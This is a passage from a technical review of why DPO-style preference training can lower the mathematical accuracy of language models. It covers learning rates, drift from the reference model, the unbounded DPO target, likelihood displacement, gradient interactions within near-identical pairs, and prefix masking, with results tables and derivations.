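The model that lost the most accuracy wrote slightly shorter answers than before. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that DPO on UltraFeedback made the answers of Tülu 2 13B 40 to 45 percent longer but improved its results on every test. Longer answers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the drop in accuracy, at least as measured on chat prompts. The paper's own training objective, which corrects for length, scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. But that gain appears to belong to a Llama 3 chat model whose answers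 standard DPO had not lengthened, so it is weak evidence that length causes the drop.

The source of the preference pairs also affects answer length. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its answers were 1,664 characters long when the pairs used the dataset's own responses and 2,198 when they used the model's. They did not report mathematics scores alongside these lengths.

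A learned style can lower accuracy without changing response length much. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF, on the same preference data. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. They also scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning on average. A model that has learned to answer immediately will make more mistakes, though it may still be able to solve the same problems step by step.

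### Learning rate and distance from the reference model

After users complained that the released SimPO models had become worse at GSM8K and MMLU, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates. The GSM8K column gives zero-shot accuracy.

| Learning rate | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.5 | 26.0 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.9 | 38.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.0 | 44.6 |
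| 10⁻⁶ | 57.4 | 53.7 |

Halving the highest learning rate avoided nearly all of the loss and kept about two thirds of the gain in chat quality. The experiment used the SimPO loss, but *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DPO. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often lowered performance substantially, sometimes below the SFT model, and 10⁻⁷ often gave the best results. However, Gemma-2-9B-it's GSM8K score under SimPO stayed between 87.4 and 88.3 at every rate from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so how high a rate is too high depends on the model.

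A high learning rate, a small β, or more passes over the data can each move a model far from its reference. The Tülu 3 developers varied all three when training an early SFT model on UltraFeedback. The scores below are averages over their whole test suite, only part of which is mathematics.

| Length-normalized DPO on UltraFeedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model before DPO | 55.7 |
| β = 2, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, three passes | 46.8 |
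| β = 5, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, three passes | 53.4 |
| β = 10, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, three passes | 55.2 |
| β = 15, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, three passes | 55.7 |
| β = 5, rate 10⁻⁷, three passes | 56.1 |
| β = 5, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, one pass | 57.3 |

Every change in settings that limited movement away from the reference model raised the score, so drift explains the lost accuracy better than the learning rate alone. Standard DPO with a β of 0.1 and three passes scored 55.2, just below the starting model.

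*GroupDPO* (2026) reports mathematics scores for an Olmo 3 7B model trained with a related loss that compares groups of answers. With a β of 2, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 38.2 percent after 200 steps and exactly zero after 1,139. The model had reached 74.2 percent on MATH500, so its later score of zero there suggests that it no longer produced usable text. Adding an NLL term prevented the collapse, but accuracy still fell between an earlier checkpoint and the last one, by 4.1 points at a β of 2 and 0.8 points at a β of 10.

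PPO shows the same pattern. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, weakening the KL penalty lowered GSM8K accuracy. In a training run of three passes, GSM8K accuracy peaked after the first pass, while AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving. A developer who judges a model only by its chat scores would therefore keep training past the peak in GSM8K accuracy.

Keeping the model close to the reference limits its gains from preference training. When Qu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 in standard DPO, the Llama 3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 19.2 to 8.7 percent, close to the SFT model's 6.8. Their GSM8K gains also came at a β of 0.01, the lowest value in Meng and colleagues' search range, so drift from the reference model can damage mathematical accuracy, but a low β does not always lead to that damage.

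Meng and colleagues also suggest that DPO may fail to make the preferred answers more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DPO-Shift* that training Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, lowered the average likelihood of the preferred answers, including on held-out pairs. They did not test mathematics in the same experiment, and a fall in the likelihood of chat answers is weak evidence about solutions to word problems.

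### Adding mathematics to the preference data

The Tülu 3 developers tested adding synthetic mathematics pairs to their preference data, but the pairs did not improve the mathematics scores and slightly lowered the overall average. The pairs should have helped if chat data harms mathematics accuracy by leaving mathematics out. The developers left them out of the final mix, and the 8B model still gained 10.5 points on MATH.

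*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares 14 preference datasets on the same 13B model, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.01. The model's reasoning score was 47.8 before training. Afterward it ranged from 46.0 with HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, to 50.9 with UltraFeedback. PRM800K, which consists of mathematics solutions, reached 49.7 with about 7,000 pairs, compared with UltraFeedback's 61,000. Mathematics data may therefore be more efficient, but two sets of Chatbot Arena conversations also produced higher scores than PRM800K.

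Removing difficult preference pairs may affect reasoning accuracy more than adding mathematics does. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* removes the hardest pairs from UltraFeedback. One of its explanations for Mistral-7B's lower GSM8K score is that these pairs often contain mathematics problems. Adding back some of the harder pairs, equal to 10 percent of the data, made the decline smaller.

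With PPO, the benefit depended on how accurately the reward model scored mathematics. Training on GSM8K's training problems with a 70B reward model raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent. Mixing more varied mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback did not consistently improve the 13B model, and it lowered the Llama 3 8B model's reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

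## What the DPO objective does not require

The results so far varied with the model, the pairs and the settings, but nearly all of these runs minimized the DPO loss or a close variant. The loss itself allows some of the failures, regardless of how a network learns or which tokens two solutions share. It does not determine whether the probability of the correct solution rises or falls, and when labels are certain, it keeps decreasing as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite margin. There is also an argument that a falling likelihood is an expected result of successful training.

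### Only the difference counts

The DPO loss constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected solutions. $Z(x)$ cancels from this margin, which makes the loss computable but also discards information. How likely the chosen solution should become depends on how good all the alternatives are, and $Z(x)$ sums over them. The margins would determine every probability if the data compared every possible answer, but real datasets compare only a handful per problem, so the loss does not determine the overall level of those answers' probabilities.

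Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that DPO is unsuitable for reasoning because it can reduce its loss just by making the wrong answer less likely. In creative writing, it may be enough for one answer to be better than another. But a solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, so training should make correct solutions more likely in absolute terms.

To test this, they sampled wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrected each solution with as few edits as possible. After dropping pairs in which more than 60 percent of the corrected text was new, they had about 4,000 pairs, on which they trained the same model with different losses. One of these, binary cross-entropy (BCE), scores the two solutions separately:

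$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen reward drops, the first term grows, and lowering the rejected solution's reward can offset at most $\log 2$ of that growth. A variant called BCO first subtracts a running average $\delta$ of the chosen and rejected rewards from each reward. In the table below, the Connect Four task is to find winning moves on a given board, and IFEval tests instruction-following.

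| Accuracy (%) | Six mathematics benchmarks | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| BCE | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO did no harm here, but it gained almost nothing in mathematics, while SFT gained 3.7 points and BCE gained 4.7 from the same pairs. Late in DPO training, the reward of the chosen solutions stopped growing while that of the rejected ones dropped steeply. This pattern is expected from Lin and Han's argument, though it is stagnation and not a clear case of likelihood displacement.

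The experiment only partly supports the argument. DPO matched BCE on Connect Four and preserved instruction-following better than SFT, so it was not generally weak at learning from these pairs. Lin and Han also give learning rates for their own losses (10⁻⁶) and for SFT, but not for DPO, which can be very sensitive to the learning rate.

BCO's success is also hard to explain by absolute rewards. For a pair whose two rewards average $\delta$, the BCO loss is $-2 \log \sigma(m/2)$, which depends only on the margin $m$, as DPO's loss does. If every reward in the dataset fell by the same amount, $\delta$ would fall with them and the loss would return to its original value. Lin and Han observed higher chosen rewards under BCO than under BCE, but the BCO formula does not guarantee them.

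The loss leaves the same freedom whether preferences reflect taste or correctness. But a chat prompt, as Yuan, Cui and colleagues noted, has many more acceptable answers than a reasoning problem that can gain the lost probability.

### Labels that are always certain

If raters prefer one chat answer to another nine times out of ten, the Bradley-Terry model translates this into a finite reward gap. Solving its formula for the gap gives

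$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that $y_1$ wins. The gap is 2.2 for a $p$ of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. A correct solution always beats a wrong one, so $p$ is 1 and the gap is infinite.

The DPO loss inherits this. If the label favors the chosen solution with probability $p$, the expected loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

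For $p$ below 1, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, and increasing the margin past that point raises it. For $p = 1$, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Changing $\beta$ does not make the best margin finite, because it only rescales the shift in log-likelihood that a margin requires, and an infinite margin requires an infinite shift at any $\beta$.

The margin can grow without limit only if the probability of the wrong solution goes to zero. The implicit reward of the chosen solution can't rise above $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$, because no probability exceeds one. If the chosen solution has a log-likelihood of −40 under the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1, its maximum reward is 4. The implicit reward of the wrong solution has no lower bound.

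In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) apply this to a whole dataset, assuming that each answer appears in only one pair and that the model can set each answer's probability separately. The loss is then lowest whenever every rejected answer has zero probability and every chosen answer keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can go to answers that aren't in the data. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a model but can't change which models minimize the loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) likewise concludes that the model overfits whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

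These results require only one label per pair, which is also typical of chat data. But human raters disagree, so similar chat pairs often have opposite labels. A model that treats similar pairs alike can't give all of them large margins. Labels based on a known final answer conflict much less, so this limit on margins is weaker in mathematics.

#### A finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) removes the infinite target by changing the reward. In place of an unlimited score, it uses the probability that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed model, which can't exceed one. Suppose the only possible answers are a correct one and a wrong one, each equally likely to be the opponent, and an answer ties with itself. The correct answer then wins with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25, a gap of 0.5. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the target in the IPO loss:

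$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( h - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO's target is a relative shift of 5 units. The pair in the earlier example had shifted by 18, so an IPO update would reduce the shift, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the squared loss with keeping the probability ratios between solutions close to the reference model's. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that with one label per pair, the DPO optimum does not depend on the reference model at any $\beta$, while the IPO optimum still moves towards it as $\beta$ grows.

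*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, however, that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not the probability of either. If the target gap between their log-likelihood changes is 5, for example, the loss is zero when the chosen solution's log-likelihood rises by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 3, and also when they fall by 15 and 20.

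#### How close training comes to the limit

Developers stop training long before any margin is infinite. Once a margin $m$ is large, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ that scales the loss gradient is close to $e^{-m}$, so if the gradient of the margin keeps its size, the margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Hu and colleagues add that early stopping, weight decay and the limits of the network constrain the outcome, which is why trained DPO models can still resemble their reference models.

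In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Choi and colleagues (2025) expect DPO to be fragile in mathematics when the labels are certain, because pushing too strongly against wrong solutions can damage the reasoning they share with correct ones. Their DPO results are fairly good, however. They sampled eight solutions from each model for each of 12,000 MATH training problems, trained for at most three passes and used a validation set to decide when to stop. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

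| Accuracy (%) | Before | SFT | DPO | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 40.8 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

DPO improved two models and left the third's accuracy unchanged when the labels were as certain as mathematics allows. The 4B model's gain depended on the learning rate. Its accuracy was 39.2 percent at 10⁻⁶, 47.9 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 34.6 at 10⁻⁵, so doubling the best rate left the model worse than before training. Varying $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.3 changed accuracy by only about three points, with the best result at 0.1. DPO can therefore work well despite its infinite target if training stops in time, but a high learning rate can push the model past that point.

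Future Policy Approximation (FPA), the method in the last column, modifies a simpler loss that Oh and colleagues call Off-RL. Off-RL rewards a higher geometric mean of the token probabilities in correct solutions and a lower one in wrong solutions. This mean lies between zero and one, so no reward has to become infinite. But the likelihoods of correct and wrong solutions both fell under Off-RL, and in a prolonged run accuracy on MATH500 dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps. Oh and colleagues did not plot the same curves for DPO, but the Off-RL run shows that correct solutions can lose likelihood without an infinite target.

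Off-RL weakens the push against a wrong solution only after the solution's probability has fallen. FPA weakens it earlier by forecasting where training is heading. It extrapolates the model's raw token scores further from the reference model's, then weights each update by the solution's probability under the extrapolated scores. On the 4B model, this raised average accuracy from 46.3 percent under Off-RL to 51.8 percent. Applying the forecast only to wrong solutions gave 47.9 percent, and applying it only to correct ones made the model collapse to 18.6 percent. Halving the penalty on wrong solutions gave 45.1 percent, slightly worse than Off-RL. The timing of the push on each solution seems to matter more than its overall strength.

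### The average over the reference model's own solutions

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that likelihoods should fall during DPO. Suppose the reference model writes many solutions to a problem, and someone averages their implicit rewards under the trained model. By the definition of KL divergence, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

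A KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The average implicit reward therefore starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as training changes the model's distribution over solutions. The equation holds for any training method, including SFT and reinforcement learning, and it holds even when training has made the model better at mathematics.

However, the average covers both correct and wrong solutions, while the chosen solutions are all correct. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time, and training raises this to 90 percent by multiplying the probability of every correct solution by 1.8 and that of every wrong one by 0.2. The log-likelihood of each correct solution rises by $\log 1.8$, about 0.59, and that of each wrong one falls by about 1.61. The average change is −0.51, as the equation requires, even though every correct solution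 has become more likely.

The change for the correct solutions alone has an exact formula too. Let $P$ be the probability of solving the problem before training and $P'$ the probability afterward, and let a plus sign restrict each model to its correct solutions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = \log \frac{P'}{P} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{+}\big)$$

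The first term is the gain from solving the problem more often, and the second is the loss from any change in how the model words its correct solutions. The gain is small. A model that starts out solving the problem half the time can gain at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, for a whole solution, and an average drop in log-probability of 0.007 per token over 100 tokens cancels that. A model can become more accurate while its old correct solutions become less likely, just because it now writes slightly differently. For on-policy pairs, a modest fall in the chosen reward is therefore weak evidence of damage.

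This formula describes fresh samples. A model can raise the likelihood of the particular solutions in its training data much further by memorizing them. The formula also doesn't apply when a developer has picked the chosen solutions for another quality, such as shortness, because they are no longer a random draw from the model's correct solutions.

Rafailov and colleagues recognize that the overall average can fall without the average for the chosen answers falling. They make a stronger claim for the common case where the reference model has already had SFT on the chosen answers. If those answers are then typical samples from the reference model, their own average must fall. In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, the rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell when SFT came first. Without SFT, the chosen rewards stayed above zero.

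For mathematics, this claim wrongly assumes that the reference model's samples match the chosen solutions. If they did, the model would write only correct solutions, and DPO would have no errors to fix. Yuan and colleagues' 7B model solved only a third of the MATH problems after SFT on UltraInteract's correct solutions. The KL equation also holds for KTO and NCA, so it can't explain why only DPO lowered that model's chosen reward.

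The argument does not apply to off-policy solutions. If the correct solutions come from another model $q$, their log-likelihood changes on average by $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This is positive whenever training brings the model closer to $q$, as SFT on those solutions does.

### Permitted and forced declines

The margin allows the chosen solution to become either more or less likely. When the labels are certain, long enough training drives the probability of the wrong solution towards zero but does not constrain the probability of the correct one. The KL equation requires a decline only on average over everything the reference model writes. This decline extends to the correct solutions when the reference model already writes almost nothing else, or when training changes their wording so much that the gain in accuracy does not make up for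 it. The objective alone therefore never requires a correct solution to lose probability. Whether it does depends on how each update affects the correct and wrong solutions together.

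## Pairs that differ in only a few tokens

Two solutions to the same word problem can be almost identical. For example, the correct one might end with "so she earns 12 × 5 = 60 dollars each week" and the wrong one with "so she earns 12 × 5 = 50 dollars each week". Their edit distance, the number of token changes that turn one solution into the other, is 1 if each number is a single token. DPO raises the probability of the correct solution and lowers that of the wrong one, so it pushes the probability of nearly every token in this pair in both directions. Several research groups suspect that this overlap makes correct solutions less likely.

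The overlap between two solutions depends on how the developer builds the pairs. Solutions that a model samples independently, as in the GSM8K experiment by Pang and colleagues, tend to diverge early. Two branches of a search tree share every step before the fork. A minimal correction of a wrong solution, like those Lin and Han obtained from Gemini, can share text with the original from beginning to end.

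### How the two gradients interact

A training step moves the parameters a small distance along $g_c - g_r$. To a first approximation, the log-likelihood of a solution then changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement. Yuan and colleagues (the group that introduced the term gradient entanglement, not the one that built UltraInteract) write the two changes as

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big)$$

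$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ and is always positive. The squared norm $\|g_c\|^2$ is the gain the correct solution would get from training on it alone. The inner product measures how much a push on one solution carries over to the other, and it is large when the same parameter changes would make both solutions more likely.

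Take squared norms of 4 for the correct solution and 9 for the wrong one, with an inner product of 5. In units of $C$, the log-likelihood of the correct solution changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and that of the wrong one by 5 − 9 = −4. Both solutions become less likely, yet the gap between them grows by 3. In general the gap grows by $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which can't be negative, so a small enough step always improves the loss on its own pair. There are three possible outcomes:

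| Inner product | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with the wrong solution's norm larger | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with the correct solution's norm larger | Rises further | Rises |

An inner product never exceeds the larger of the two squared norms, so the correct solution can't fall while the wrong one rises.

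Similar gradients therefore make a correct solution less likely only when the wrong solution has the longer gradient. The correct solution's probability falls when the cosine between the two gradients exceeds $\|g_c\|/\|g_r\|$. In the example, the cosine is 0.83 and the ratio is 0.67. If the gradients had equal length, the ratio would be 1, which a cosine cannot exceed, so the probability could not fall. A token's gradient tends to be longer when the model assigns the token a low probability, and a model that has just had SFT on correct solutions should assign lower probabilities to wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer's gradient often had the larger norm in their experiments.

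They also propose dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting. In the example, the correct solution would then gain 0.33 and the wrong one would lose 0.5, as intended, even though the cosine would still be 0.83.

This problem also occurs with pairs that are less alike. Two summaries of the same Reddit post are rarely near copies, but when Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on such summaries with DPO, the preferred and rejected summaries usually both became less likely. In another run on the same dataset, both became more likely.

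### One wrong number, position by position

The formulas treat a solution as a whole and don't show which tokens lose probability. To find out, Yuan and colleagues analyze a pair of equally long texts that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle. Their simplified model has no network, so training directly adjusts the scores that the softmax function turns into next-token probabilities at each position. The gradient of a token's log-probability is then one minus the token's probability with respect to its own score, and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other token's score.

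The words "so she earns 12 × 5 =" appear before the two solutions differ. They follow the same context in both, so their gradients are equal and cancel. DPO therefore gives these tokens no signal, whether the reasoning in them is good or bad.

**At the difference.** Let $s_j$ be the probability of the correct token, 60, and $s_k$ that of the wrong token, 50. Both follow the same context, so most of the two gradients cancels again. What remains is a push of +1 on the score of 60 and −1 on the score of 50. The log-probabilities change by

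$$\Delta \log s_j \approx 1 - s_j + s_k, \qquad \Delta \log s_k \approx -(1 + s_j - s_k)$$

in units of $C$. If the model gives 60 a probability of 0.6 and 50 a probability of 0.3, the correct token gains 0.7 and the wrong one loses 1.3. The theorem in the main text of the paper has the signs of $s_j$ and $s_k$ reversed, which would make the gain 1.3, but the derivation in its appendix ends with the version above. A token that already has a probability of one can't gain anything, and only the appendix version gives zero in that case.

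**After the difference.** Both solutions continue with "dollars each week", but one continuation follows 60 and the other follows 50, so the model may give the same word two different probabilities. Call them $s_c$ in the correct solution and $s_r$ in the wrong one. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the shared token's log-probability in the correct solution would change by

$$-2\,(1 - s_c)(s_c - s_r)$$

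which is negative whenever the correct context makes the token likelier. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is 0.04. DPO raises the token after 60 and lowers it after 50, but a token at 0.9 has little room to rise and so a short gradient, while a token at 0.7 has a longer one. The downward push wins in both contexts.

| Change in log-likelihood, in units of $C$ | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
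|---|---|---|
| All tokens before the number | 0 | 0 |
| The number | +0.70 | −1.30 |
| Each shared token after it | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Total with 18 shared tokens after the number | −0.02 | −3.46 |

With 17 or fewer such tokens, the correct solution still becomes more likely overall. With 18 it becomes less likely, and each additional token lowers its likelihood further. The correct number becomes more likely in every case. The whole solution can therefore become less likely even as the arithmetic improves, if only the words after the number lose likelihood.

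### Assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation uses one set of adjustable scores at each position for both contexts after the number. If each context had its own scores, the word "dollars" after 60 would receive only the upward push and would gain 0.02 instead of losing 0.04. A real network falls between these two cases because it computes both predictions with the same parameters but from different activations.

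Following the paper that proposed DPO-Positive, a modified loss, Yuan and colleagues also assume that the correct context makes each shared token more likely and every alternative less likely. The sign of the result depends on this assumption. If "dollars" is equally likely after 60 and after 50, which seems natural for a unit of money, the change is zero. If its probability were 0.7 after the correct number and 0.9 after the wrong one, the shared token would gain 0.12.

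The assumption is most plausible for later text that depends on the number, such as a total computed from it. But a wrong solution's error usually carries forward, so its total would differ too and would not be a shared token. If solutions are labeled by their final answer, one that matches a correct solution except for a wrong intermediate number would still reach the right answer and count as correct. With these labels, a pair can differ in exactly one number only if that number is the final answer, which usually has little text after it.

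The size of the effect is just as sensitive to the assumed probabilities. Language models predict much of a routine sentence with near certainty. If the shared tokens had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, each would lose only 0.0002, and it would take about 3,500 of them to cancel a gain of 0.7. The size also depends on the assumption of a two-token vocabulary. If the remaining probability were spread thinly over thousands of other tokens, the loss at 0.9 and 0.7 would be about 0.02, and it would take 36 shared tokens to outweigh the gain.

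In a real network, the shared beginning does not stay fixed either. DPO gives it no signal of its own, but the push on the differing tokens changes parameters that the beginning also uses. The appendix to the paper works through a case where the two solutions differ only in their last token and training adjusts only the network's last layer. If the model initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens that includes both endings, the log-likelihood of the correct solution changes by

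$$\|h\|^2 + \sum_{i} \langle a_i, d\rangle$$

in units of $C$. Here $h$ is the vector of activations from which the last layer predicts the final token, $a_i$ is the gradient of the shared token at position $i$, and $d$ is the difference between the gradients of the two final tokens. The first term is the correct final token's gain. The sum is the side effect on the shared tokens, which can be positive or negative and has more terms when the beginning is longer. It might be negative if the wrong number also appears earlier in both solutions, perhaps as a quantity quoted from the problem. Making "50" less likely at the end would then make it less likely there too, provided the activations at the two positions are similar.

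Finally, the calculation covers only one small step on one pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Answers similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When training used many pairs, the updates from one pair also affected related answers in others, and this interference could lower the probability of a preferred answer. Updates from other pairs can therefore make a correct solution less likely, even when its own pair would make it more likely.

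Lin and Han's minimally corrected solutions are about as close to the one-number example as real mathematics data gets, and DPO did not clearly make them less likely. A small edit distance therefore does not always lead to displacement.

### A test with sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The prompts were short tweets with positive or negative sentiment, such as "1 week to my Birthday!" The chosen response named the correct sentiment, and the rejected response named the opposite one. They varied the shared wording around the label to control how many identical tokens came before and after it. They trained the model with SFT and then with DPO.

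| Format | Chosen response for a positive tweet | Chosen log-likelihood under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |

The order matches the position-by-position calculation. Also as predicted, the cosine between the two gradients was negative for most of training with single-token responses. With a suffix, it was positive and increased with the number of shared tokens. When shared text appeared on both sides of the label, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of some identical tokens had cosines close to 1.

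However, the chosen responses with a suffix became less likely, even though the inner product was still small enough for the formula to predict a gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. Alternatively, SFT may have already made the fixed wording nearly certain, so that the probabilities of those tokens could hardly rise and any disturbance lowered them. The experiment shows that shared text after the difference can turn a gain into a loss, but it doesn't confirm the formula's account of when that happens. It also used a few fixed phrases instead of reasoning, and a model that has learned to write "Positive" more often has improved at the task even if "based on my judgement" becomes less likely.

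### Shared beginnings in search trees

A lack of signal can itself be a problem. SFT trains a model on every step of a correct solution, whereas DPO teaches it nothing directly about the steps that both solutions in a pair share. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes this for pairs built from a search tree. In one example, the correct path is "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 = 11" and the wrong path has 15 in place of 11. Everything before the last number cancels in the DPO loss, so only 11 and 15 receive a gradient.

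Their own method builds a pair at every step. The model writes ten candidate next steps, scores them itself and keeps the best five, and the search continues until it has selected complete paths. A step on a selected path becomes the chosen text, its rejected siblings become the rejected texts, and the steps before it become part of the prompt. The loss is still standard DPO. An early step that would have been a shared prefix in a full-path pair, with no effect on the loss, is now compared directly with its alternatives. The pair contains no text from later steps.

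On SVAMP word problems, this worked better than SFT on the selected paths for all three models. LLaMA 2 7B reached 46.0 percent accuracy, compared with 43.1 percent under SFT. LLaMA 2 13B reached 50.0 percent, compared with 44.6, and Mistral 7B reached 69.3 percent, compared with 59.0. The labels came from the models' own scores and required no known answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran a much smaller direct test of full-path pairs, using only LLaMA 2 7B on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining two facts, where the shared beginning made up 28 percent of the text. They report that training on full paths did worse than SFT, lowering accuracy by 4.6 percent in relative terms, or about one and a half percentage points (two of Bamboogle's 125 questions). The step-level version also had more comparisons per problem and more precise labels, so the missing signal for the shared beginning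 is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Masking the shared beginning

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem of shared beginnings by removing them from the loss. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning paths from a search tree, then trained it with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect paths. Plain DPO raised the share of problems on which the model never reached a final answer from 5 to 32 percent on MATH and from 2 to 94 percent on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. The model often kept repeating itself or reconsidering its work until it ran out of space.

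They then added four changes one at a time, in this order: shorter correct paths, a version of DPO that assumes a small chance that each label is wrong, an SFT loss on the correct path, and a mask that set the log-probabilities of the shared beginning to zero.

| Accuracy (%) | After SFT | Plain DPO | DPO with the first three changes | With masking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
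| MATH (500 problems) | 51.4 | 41.8 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| AIME (60 problems) | 15.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Blocksworld | 12.4 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

Yin and colleagues argue that the mask lets the model focus on the parts that differ. But plain DPO already ignores the shared beginning. Write the correct solution as a prefix $p$ followed by $u$, and the wrong one as the same prefix followed by $v$. The margin is

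$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x, p)}\right] - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, p)}\right]$$

and the two terms for $p$ cancel. Deleting them changes neither the loss nor its gradient. The version that allows for wrong labels also depends only on $m$, so masking can't affect it either. Any benefit must come from somewhere else.

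The SFT loss is one candidate. Yin and colleagues say the mask works like the one for padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch the same length. If they applied the same mask to the SFT loss, that loss would no longer have raised the probability of the shared beginning, and training would have concentrated on the later part of each correct path. This would have affected training, but in a different way from the one they describe.

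Length normalization would also make masking matter. Suppose the log-ratio of the shared prefix is −6, the correct solution has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 200. Dividing by length gives −0.06 and −0.03, which no longer cancel. *Marco-o1 v2* writes its loss without dividing by length, but some training software averages over tokens for certain losses. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, could also give the two copies of the prefix slightly different log-ratios, and so could rounding.

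The differences may also be due to chance. The gain on MATH is 12 problems out of 500, and the score on AIME fell. Only the gain on Blocksworld looks substantial. The developers had already chosen wrong paths that shared as little as possible with the correct ones, which left less text for the mask to cover.

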